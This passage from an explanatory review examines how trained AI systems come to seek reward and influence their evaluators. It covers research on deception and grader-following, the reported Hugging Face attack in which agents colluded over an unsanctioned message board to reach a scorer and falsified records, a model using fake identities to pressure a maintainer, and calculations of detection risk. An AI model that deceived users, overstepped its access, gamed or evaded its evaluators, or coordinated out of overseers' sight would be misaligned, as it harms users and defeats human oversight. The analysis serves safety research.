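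Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One, mixing standard safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, so a developer might wrongly conclude that it had worked.

The other remedy was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model switched from inventing bookings to a subtler deception, discouraging people from making them. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. The model's ticket search had failed, and instead of admitting this, it suggested that the user try a shorter film first.

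Most of what the model learned was quick exploits that raised the next rating, such as lying about a booking or giving an agreeable answer about politics. The advice conversations come closer to long-term influence, because the model gains by changing what the user does. If a user skips a dose of medicine and feels fine, the model's later replies get better ratings. Training could reinforce this because it selected whole conversations instead of single replies. But everything happened within one conversation, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to influence its evaluator even when the horizon is short.

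A longer horizon might even have prevented some of the deception. In one conversation, the model tells a couple that it has reserved a table for their anniversary, although the reservation system was down. The couple will find out at the restaurant, so if they rated the model after the dinner, the lie would lower its reward.

Williams and colleagues also let the trained models reason in private before replying. Some of this reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, the models produced distorted arguments that the behavior rewarded in training was right. A developer who looked only for explicit plans to manipulate people could therefore miss the problem.

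Williams and colleagues simulated the users in these experiments and don't claim that the ratings are typical of real people, but they argue that a small minority of such users would be enough. As initial evidence that the same incentive exists with human raters, they cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues on how models could learn to convince people that a wrong answer was right. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater judging it, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses as it might with an ordinary user.

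### Cheating that training rewarded

An agent may be able to access the computer that runs its test suite, even though flattery doesn't work on the tests. In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it didn't intend to release. One of them later drove an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI searched the training runs for the origins of the model's behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe the results.

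In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing its code. It could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original code, copied that code into its submission, and received a high reward. According to OpenAI, training then reinforced this behavior.

Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a test social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its web browser had administrator rights, used it to give itself the same rights, and then changed the time. OpenAI counts this as out-of-scope behavior that earned a reward and that training could therefore reinforce, though one could argue that it wasn't cheating, since the post did show the requested time.

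Both are multi-step hacks, because the break-ins earned no reward by themselves. They therefore support the premise that rewarding a whole run can teach an agent to gain access first and use it later. They don't show that a longer horizon makes this more likely, because OpenAI had no copy of the model trained on the same tasks with a shorter horizon for comparison.

OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that, as training went on, they tried more often to search for hidden files, inspect network settings and test the limits of the available tools. We would expect this increase if reward was reinforcing such attempts, but a model may also find more weaknesses to try as it becomes more capable.

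Some of the training tasks were impossible because OpenAI had set them up incorrectly. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. On May 12, another agent, which was missing a file, left a note on the same server asking other agents to upload it.

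Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, turning the server into an unofficial message board. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to unapproved channels. In one of the training runs it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

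### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. Of these tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It also intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

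OpenAI shut down the first message board in early July, after heavy use by agents crashed the package server. It restarted its tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had built a new board on the rebuilt server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the new board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

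| Date in July | What agents gained |
|---|---|
| 8 | A new message board and access to the internet |
| 9 | Control of another organization's test environment, hosted on a cloud platform |
| 10 | 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online |
| 11 | Private files from Hugging Face, then the ability to run code on its servers |
| 12 | Administrator-level access to groups of Hugging Face servers |
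| 13 | Administrator credentials for OpenAI's package server |
| 19 | Administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers |

This had been going on for 11 days when a security alert led OpenAI to stop the tests on July 19. By then, agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents developed a universal cheat that let them work out the flag for any task. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their work to see whether they had used the specified weakness. Because they already had the answers but expected this check, they mainly tried to find a way to make a stolen flag look legitimate.

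According to METR, agents tried to replace the program they had to attack with an easier version, alter the records of what they had done, and interfere with the scoring itself. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from Hugging Face's private data. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer or its source code, and this was the main motive for about 60. For about 30 others, the main motive was to get solutions or records of other attempts. METR used an AI model to classify these motives and didn't check the classifications in detail, so the numbers are approximate.

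The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the one they had already worked out. The attack didn't improve their scores, but it is strong evidence that agents will try to influence an evaluator when they expect that to help them pass.

Some of the tampering succeeded on a small scale. In about 7% of the records METR examined, an agent had made the record of a command differ from what happened. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, though it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. The agents were almost always trying to fool the automated scorer. METR found very little reasoning about deceiving people, though some agents gave malicious code harmless-looking descriptions when they submitted it to Hugging Face.

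The agents gathered influence over many steps, acquiring access before they could use it, like the shop agent that asks for database access in January. Many attacked without a clear idea of how it would help them, in case they found something useful. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, 66 expressed a general interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others. They ran risky experiments on the scorer or on the program they were supposed to attack, knowing that a failure would probably ruin their own run. Often they expected to fail anyway, so they gave up little, but an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to take these risks for others. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents had learned to collaborate in training and carried this over to situations where it wasn't wanted. That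 fits the behavior better than a simple desire for reward does.

How much a long training horizon contributed is less clear, because neither OpenAI nor METR compared models trained with different horizons. OpenAI trained the research model while the first message board was in use, and it believes that training reinforced both the improvised communication and the probing for weaknesses. METR did not investigate how training produced the behavior.

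Agents that OpenAI let work longer were more likely to join the message board. This supports the premise that longer runs offer more opportunities, but it concerns run length during testing, not the training horizon. Being stuck also mattered a great deal, since the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

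The test conditions contributed too. When OpenAI later ran similar tests with the instructions and software from its products, attacks on its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in July never used the message board.

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% took part. Many recognized that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few refused, but METR found none that tried to alert a person.

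### Pressure on a software maintainer

Later that month, another company's model tried to manipulate a real person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a flag, with internet access enabled and the usual safeguards against hacking disabled.

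In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

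The agent also sent harmful files to real people and left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

This case shows that a model can make a long, deceptive effort to change a person's decision without anyone telling it to deceive. The agent was trying to get the code approved so that it could complete its task. This was not reward tampering, because the maintainer had no say in whether the agent passed the exercise. But an agent could use the same methods on a person who does issue its reward.

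The plan took many steps because a fake account only works once someone believes it. AISI attributes the behavior partly to the agent's persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going out of bounds. But in others, the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended. None of this shows how training produced the behavior, so the case provides little evidence about training horizons.

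The agent may have believed that the maintainer was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the situation in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

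The rate of unsanctioned actions in the original exercise also differed widely between models. Mythos 5 took them in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The five other models took none in a combined 44 runs. Those runs are too few to show that the five models are safe, since a true rate of 5% would produce no incidents about a tenth of the time.

Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news article, reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from models recognizing that they are being tested. In the second case, they might still try to manipulate a maintainer when they don't suspect a test.

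## How far ahead does a trained model look for reward?

There is little direct evidence on how far ahead trained models look for reward. Experiments show that some trained models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards, but most of the tasks were short, and the results don't show whether the models also care about reward in later weeks or in other runs. Episode length limits which actions training can reinforce, but it doesn't determine what the trained model aims for, which might be reward, the task itself, or something else that correlated with a high score.

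### Does training on reward produce a model that wants reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning probably won't care mainly about reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot is processing information about trash and cans when the reward arrives, so training strengthens the parts of its network that recognize trash and pick it up. If the robot later learns that the button controls its training, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, since rewarding itself for pressing buttons would train it to do that instead of collecting trash.

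Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Most reward hacking doesn't show that an agent meets this definition. An agent that memorizes the test dates for a calendar program would produce the same program whether it was after reward, trying to make the tests pass, or following a learned habit of hard-coding answers.

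Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Turner also points to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

Critics reply that in practice only reward itself always accompanies high reward. Suppose 2% of coding tasks have faulty tests that reject correct programs. An agent that aims to write correct programs fails on those tasks, while an equally skilled agent that aims to pass the tests can succeed on all of them. Training should gradually favor the agent that aims to pass, and the more flaws it can recognize in its evaluator, the larger its advantage. Turner answers that training reinforces only what an agent tries, rather than comparing all possible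 agents, and that an agent that understands its own training could avoid trying things that would change its goals.

Language models weaken Turner's case in one respect. The trash robot starts out knowing nothing about reward, but a language model has read about rewards, graders and misbehaving AI before reinforcement learning begins. From the first task, it can think about what a grader will reward, and training can strengthen that thinking. Turner, who had not analyzed this case in 2022, now accepts that it makes reward seeking more likely but still doubts that ordinary training will produce an agent that pursues the reward signal at the expense of its task. In an Anthropic experiment that gave a model increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, the model rewrote its own reward function in well under 1% of trials.

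### Following the grader or someone else

An agent that does what its user wants and one that does what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the user and the grader agree. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how much its behavior changed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

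The researchers taught the model the grader's preference by training it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, written as if the preference were real. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model may suspect that such a statement is a test. The documents described what the grader liked but not how AI models responded to it, so the model couldn't simply imitate behavior it had read about.

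A single belief wasn't enough. In early experiments, models that learned what one party preferred often inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers feature $f$, such as single quotation marks in code, while a rival party prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

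$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{rival wants } f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy's work has the feature. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the rival has a gap of −100. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero.

They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The features were matters of coding style with no right answer. The documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership, or an invented European law that served as a control. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each of them grew between the earliest checkpoint and the latest. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gaps changed comparatively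 little. The models had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to every authority they had read about.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. An agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

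| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The late checkpoint mostly did whatever it believed the grader rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report.

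The method also responded to training known to produce cheating. Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average grader gap was higher after this training than in the original version for both models, at 86 points compared with 33 for one and 15 compared with 2 for the other.

The o3 trend warrants caution because it comes from one training run, and released models also receive safety training. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks, including one in which agents worked through programming exercises in a realistic environment. When Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a model they had trained to please users, the method gave the wrong answer on three of the four sets, although they attribute this to weak training of that model.

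Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a model that, like the trash robot, has no interest in its evaluator. They don't quite meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer either, because an agent that breaks its promise also finishes its task. In one example that comes closer, a user asked a late checkpoint for an odd number, a stray block of text suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues handpicked that example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

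The experiment can't show how far ahead the models look for reward. A model pursuing a high score on its current task and a model pursuing high scores for every future copy of itself would both use the quotation marks the grader prefers.

### Where an episode really ends

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever looks like a natural unit, such as a game or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the span over which training directly pressures a model to care about the consequences of its actions. A developer who thinks only about the intuitive episode may misjudge which strategies training rewards.

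Suppose a developer runs the shop agent in one-week sessions, each with a fresh conversation. If the developer trains the agent's actions in each session only on that week's ratings, the incentivized episode is a week, and training puts no direct pressure on the agent to give up ratings this week for better ratings in later weeks. But if the developer uses the annual rating to train the actions in all 52 sessions, the incentivized episode is a year, even though each conversation still covers only a week.

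The incentivized episode can also be shorter than a single conversation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. If an agent finishes a task and then receives a separate reward for honestly confessing any cheating, the confession is a new episode. An agent that cares only about reward in its current episode could cheat on the task and report it a minute later, because the cheating and the confession are rewarded separately.

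### How an outer loop can reward effects across episodes

Developers can unintentionally extend how far ahead training pushes a model to look for reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied systems whose outputs change the inputs they later receive. A news recommender is one such system if its choices change what readers like. It could improve its score by learning to predict readers better or by making them more predictable.

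Their simplest test resembles a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own future. Each episode lasts one step, and the agent can cooperate or defect. Suppose defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next episode's reward by 1. An agent trained only on its current reward should learn to defect, even though always cooperating would earn about 50 more over 100 episodes than always defecting.

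Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains several agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. This comparison can favor agents that cooperated, because they benefit from their own earlier choices. Adding the loop led some agents to cooperate, although each agent's own training still counted only the current reward. Some Q-learning agents cooperated even without an outer loop, so how far ahead the training pressure extends can also depend on the training algorithm.

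The same mechanism that rewards cooperation can also reward manipulation. In a simulated recommender system, the outer loop increased how much the system changed its users. Krueger and colleagues proposed regularly moving each agent to a different environment, so that it doesn't benefit from changes it made earlier.

Ordinary product development can act as an outer loop. If a company trains eight versions of a shop agent on one-hour tasks and keeps the one with the best sales after six months, it selects for effects that take six months to appear. This pressure is weak compared with training, since choosing one version out of eight provides at most three bits of information. It could still matter if one version already tends to influence its customers or evaluators.

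### Reward in one episode or in many

An on-episode reward seeker aims only at reward in its current episode. A beyond-episode reward seeker also aims at reward in other episodes, for example reward for every copy of the same model. If the shop agent cares only about this year's reward, it has no reason to help next year's agent. If it also cares about next year's reward, it might leave a database password where the next agent will find it, or hide a weakness in the ratings system so that nobody fixes it.

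A 2026 analysis of these two goals starts with what a model learns before reinforcement learning. People usually write about an AI system as a single character, not as thousands of separate copies. A model that learns to think of itself as a single character may seek reward for all its copies once it starts to seek reward.

Training can penalize the goal of earning reward beyond the current episode, but only when episodes affect each other. For example, a model that hacked one task might be able to earn reward in a separate episode by honestly reporting how it did the task. If it seeks reward across episodes, it may hide the hack so that the hack keeps working, and lose the reward for honesty. Similarly, if many copies work on one program and the developer scores each on its own part, a copy that neglects its part to help the others gets a lower score. If episodes are isolated, the model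 has no opportunity to give up reward in one episode to gain more in others, so training has little to penalize and the goal can survive.

When training does penalize the wider goal, it may narrow that goal to the current episode. This could be a small change, because the two goals differ mainly in whose reward counts. Alternatively, the model may learn to hide the wider goal by acting like an on-episode reward seeker during training, so that training no longer penalizes it. Hiding the goal requires the model to understand its training and plan around it, which takes extra reasoning and may lead to mistakes that lower its reward. The model must also keep resisting the many chances training offers to help its other copies.

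Other pressures favor models that hide their goals. A reward seeker already pays attention to how people judge it, which is much of what it needs to avoid detection. Developers test models before release and may reject those that misbehave, so a model that hides its goal is more likely to reach users, though an on-episode reward seeker has no reason to care whether it is released.

The analysis assigns tentative credences of 55% to on-episode reward seeking, 25% to beyond-episode reward seeking with concealment, and 20% to beyond-episode reward seeking without concealment. These are one author's judgments of how likely the three kinds of reward seeker are relative to each other in the near future. They don't estimate how likely a model is to seek reward at all. If one model in five did, the two beyond-episode kinds, at a combined 45%, would make up 9% of all models.

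The little experimental evidence available is mixed. When researchers asked a model trained to hack rewards to write instructions for a hack detector, it reasoned about how to weaken the detector, even though the detector wouldn't be used in that episode. Another model with strong reward-hacking tendencies showed no sign of seeking reward beyond the episode, and it didn't cover for copies of itself when it monitored them for hacking. The OpenAI agents that risked their own runs to help others acted somewhat like models that seek reward beyond the episode, but a habit of collaboration would also explain their behavior.

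### Fitness-seeking

A model could pursue something other than reward and still do well in training. Redwood Research uses "fitness-seeking" for a wider family of goals that involve doing well under the process that shapes and selects a model. These goals can be narrower or wider than reward in the current episode.

A narrow kind of reward seeker cares only about the return credited to its current action. When a run has a single reward at the end, every action has the same return, so this agent behaves exactly like an on-episode reward seeker. The two can differ when training rewards steps separately, because the narrow one wouldn't give up reward for its current action to help a later one.

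A model with a wider goal would try to preserve its own behavior into deployment, giving up reward now if that made deployment more likely. Redwood calls such a model an influence seeker and expects it to be harder to notice than an on-episode reward seeker, which aims only for reward in the current episode. Developers could test for the difference by honestly offering a model control over its own reward in an isolated environment. An on-episode reward seeker should accept, because it loses nothing if the developers then withdraw it, whereas an influence seeker should decline, since accepting could prevent its deployment. Developers who keep training until they no longer see reward seeking may therefore be left with a model whose goals extend further into the future. The test may also fail because the model doesn't treat the offer as genuine.

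Models in deployment often receive no reward, so it isn't clear what a reward seeker would then count as its current episode. If it counts one short task as the episode, it has little time to take control away from people. Taking control becomes a much more plausible way to secure a high reward if it counts its whole deployment as one episode.

A model's goals might also change after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that ambitious goals could replace short-sighted ones during deployment. Only one agent would have to adopt a long-term goal, perhaps because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task. It could then pass the goal to other agents through shared notes or memory. OpenAI's agents learned from each other to leave notes, which shows that behavior can spread this way, but nobody has shown that a long-term goal would.

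### Does influence pay off soon enough?

Some researchers doubt that current training encourages long schemes, because training reinforces influence over an evaluator only if it increases reward within the reward window, the time between an action and the last reward that can reinforce it. These windows are still fairly short. If a coding agent's run lasts four hours, training can't reinforce a request for access that becomes useful three days later. Developers also often confine training runs to a closed software environment, which leaves the agent few people or outside systems to influence.

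This objection applies to the shop agent's year-long plan but not to hacks that fit inside the window, such as when the OpenAI agent copied a software library's original code.

The usual reply is that the window will grow, because developers want agents that can do useful work over weeks or months. An agent managing a project may need to make choices whose value becomes clear only near the end, so a developer who wants to reward those choices by their results has to include the end of the project in the episode.

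Long episodes make training slow, though. If training needs 1,000 rounds of updates and each round has to wait for the previous one, four-hour episodes would take about five and a half months, and one-week episodes would take 19 years. Running many agents at once provides more data per round but doesn't shorten the wait. Developers could avoid this wait by simulating a year of business in a few hours, which would still give the agent a long optimization horizon. The agent might then learn to manipulate simulated customers or a simulated ratings system, and try the same methods on real ones.

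Training models for useful long tasks may not require equally long windows either, since skills learned on shortened tasks can carry over to longer ones, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The finding gives developers a reason to try short windows first, though it is unclear how far it holds for work that takes months.

The reward window may not limit how far ahead a model plans. A ten-year-old can pursue a thirty-year career plan without ever having been rewarded for completing one. This argument was originally about hypothetical AI systems that learn and plan more as people do, so it may not apply to current language models, though their training data describes many plans that take years. Short reward windows would keep training from directly reinforcing a year-long scheme, but a model that had learned to seek influence for some other reason could still attempt one.

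## When does waiting for the outcome make judgment more reliable?

Waiting makes a judgment more reliable when it gives the evaluator facts that the agent can't change. A forecaster can't affect a question that has already resolved, and a customer who has unpacked a television can see whether a chatbot described it correctly. Waiting also gives people more time to catch an agent that tampers, but this doesn't help if the agent can disable or evade whatever would catch it.

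### Forecasts that can't change the outcome

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a small language model on questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and asked for the probability $\hat{p}$ that the event would happen. The reward was

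$$R = -(\hat{p} - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared error is called the Brier score, and lower scores are better. If the model believes the probability is $q$, its expected reward is $-(\hat{p}-q)^2 - q(1-q)$, which is highest when it reports $q$. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. For example, a model that believes an event is 70% likely expects a reward of −0.21 if it reports 70%, and −0.30 if it reports 100%.

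These events were over before training began, so the agent had no control incentive over them, no matter how much time passed between the forecast date and the result.

On 1,265 later questions, the best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, had an average Brier score of 0.190. The model scored 0.215 before training, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and market prices scored 0.151. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Training on distant outcomes improved the model's forecasts without giving it any reason to interfere with events.

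A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest forecasts if the training algorithm distorts it. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which shrinks the rare, large penalties for confident mistakes. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division.

The agent might also find out the answer instead of predicting it. Turtel and colleagues used each training question only once, in chronological order, because models that saw questions again memorized the results. They also removed test questions if the headlines contained information from after the forecast date. Such leaks are harder to avoid when the agent does its own research. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let an agent search the web during training but filtered out anything published after each question's cutoff. Their model scored 0.254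 on 265 questions, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the running cost.

A real delay removes the need for such a filter. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes training on questions that were still open when the agent made its forecast, so the agent couldn't find the answer online. Some of them resolved three to seven days later. *FutureWorld* (2026) presents a training environment with a continuous supply of live questions. In both cases, waiting makes the reward harder to hack, as long as the forecasts don't affect the events.

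### When people act on the forecast

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect events. That assumption may fail once people read the forecasts. A private forecast of the copper price has almost no effect on the price, but a forecast that many traders follow could move it.

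Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability $p$ that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The real probability of a run then becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

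Three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, are accurate once published. Applying the Brier score to this formula shows which forecast the AI would prefer.

| Published probability of a run | Actual probability after publication | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best Brier score by announcing that a run on the bank is certain. This forecast is inaccurate, and it makes a run over nine times as likely as the accurate forecast of 10% would. Brier scores are better for events that are easier to predict, and the AI can make a run easier to predict by frightening the bank's customers.

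Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast can influence the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes favors an inaccurate forecast. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the highest-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. This is impossible for questions with three or more possible answers.

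The training method also matters. If developers repeatedly retrain a forecaster on the outcomes that followed its earlier forecasts, and treat those outcomes as fixed, its forecasts end up accurate or nearly so. By contrast, ordinary reinforcement learning on live questions reinforces a forecast based on whatever follows, including anything the forecast itself caused.

Training only on past questions may not prevent this problem either. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that a model might learn to choose whichever forecast has the highest expected score. On past questions, that would be the honest forecast, but after release the model could exploit its influence over events. The paper proposes a zero-sum competition between forecasters. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead combines audits with a scoring rule designed to deter manipulation.

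### Judging advice after the consequences

When a person rates advice immediately, the rating depends on what they expect to happen, and the adviser can influence that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing evaluators the consequences before they rate the advice would make deception less rewarding.

In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask about it because only the chatbot can see the full specifications. The customer then buys one of the products or nothing. A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, either immediately or after learning whether the product met the requirement. The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 such comparisons.

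A separate score measured the real benefit to the customer. It was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1.

Immediate feedback produced a chatbot with an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average benefit of −0.71, which was worse for customers than buying nothing. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Feedback after the outcome lowered the satisfaction rating to 0.41 but raised the benefit to 0.18.

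Liang and colleagues then tested similar chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after those who bought learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
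| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, so their immediate ratings gave almost no sign that one was misleading them. The experiment used ten shopping scenarios with assigned requirements and prewritten replies, so the effect size may differ in real shops.

The training didn't involve a real wait, because another model simulated the outcome. The simulation didn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating couldn't make the simulated television better. Even a weak simulator helped, with an average benefit of 0.12 when the small model being trained also simulated the outcomes.

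How much of the future does an evaluator need to see? If the evaluator sees $N$ steps and later benefits are discounted by $\gamma$, Liang and colleagues show that the unseen part can change the comparison between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r}-\underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\underline{r}$ are the largest and smallest possible benefits per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and benefits between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. Looking further ahead therefore makes the judgment more accurate, provided that the agent can't influence the evaluator in the meantime.

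Farquhar and colleagues argue that using hindsight feedback to correct flattery, a single-step hack, can bring back multi-step hacks. If the chatbot also handles complaints after the sale, it could sell the wrong television and then persuade the customer that the picture is 8K before asking for a rating. Farquhar and colleagues would rather have evaluators predict whether an action will be useful, without seeing its results, and use other methods to catch flattery. In their own experiment, multi-step hacking returned when approval was based on outcomes.

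The shopping experiment can't settle this disagreement, because the chatbot couldn't act between the sale and the rating. Hindsight feedback looks like a good choice for advice whose results the adviser can't alter or misrepresent. It is much riskier for an agent like the one that runs the online shop, which keeps working on the ratings database until the final score arrives.

### The risk of getting caught

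If people have an independent 1% chance of noticing tampering at each step, they will miss it for 10 steps about 90% of the time, but for 500 steps only 0.7% of the time.

This can reverse the earlier result that spending 10 periods to raise later rewards by 25% is worthwhile in every run longer than 50 periods. Suppose that people notice with probability $q$ in each period, starting with the first, and that getting caught cancels the reward for the whole run. Influence earns more than honest work over $T$ periods only if

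$$(1-q)^T \times 1.25\,(T-10) > T$$

If the risk of being caught is above about 0.12% per period, influencing the evaluator isn't worthwhile in a run of any length. At 0.1%, it is worthwhile only in runs of 71 to 157 periods. In shorter runs the agent has too little time to benefit, and in longer ones it is too likely to be caught. The same reasoning applies to the agent's chance of finding an opportunity to influence the evaluator. As runs get longer, that chance levels off because it can't exceed 100%, while the chance of staying undetected keeps falling.

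However, these results depend on the risk staying the same at every step and for every method. Suppose half of an agent's methods are impossible to detect, and people notice the others with a probability of 2% per step. The average risk at the start is still 1%, but in long runs the agent is far more likely to tamper without being caught. The table compares this case with one where the agent disables the detector after 10 steps.

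| Steps since tampering began | Undetected, 1% risk at every step | Undetected, half the methods invisible | Undetected, detector disabled after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50% | 90% |

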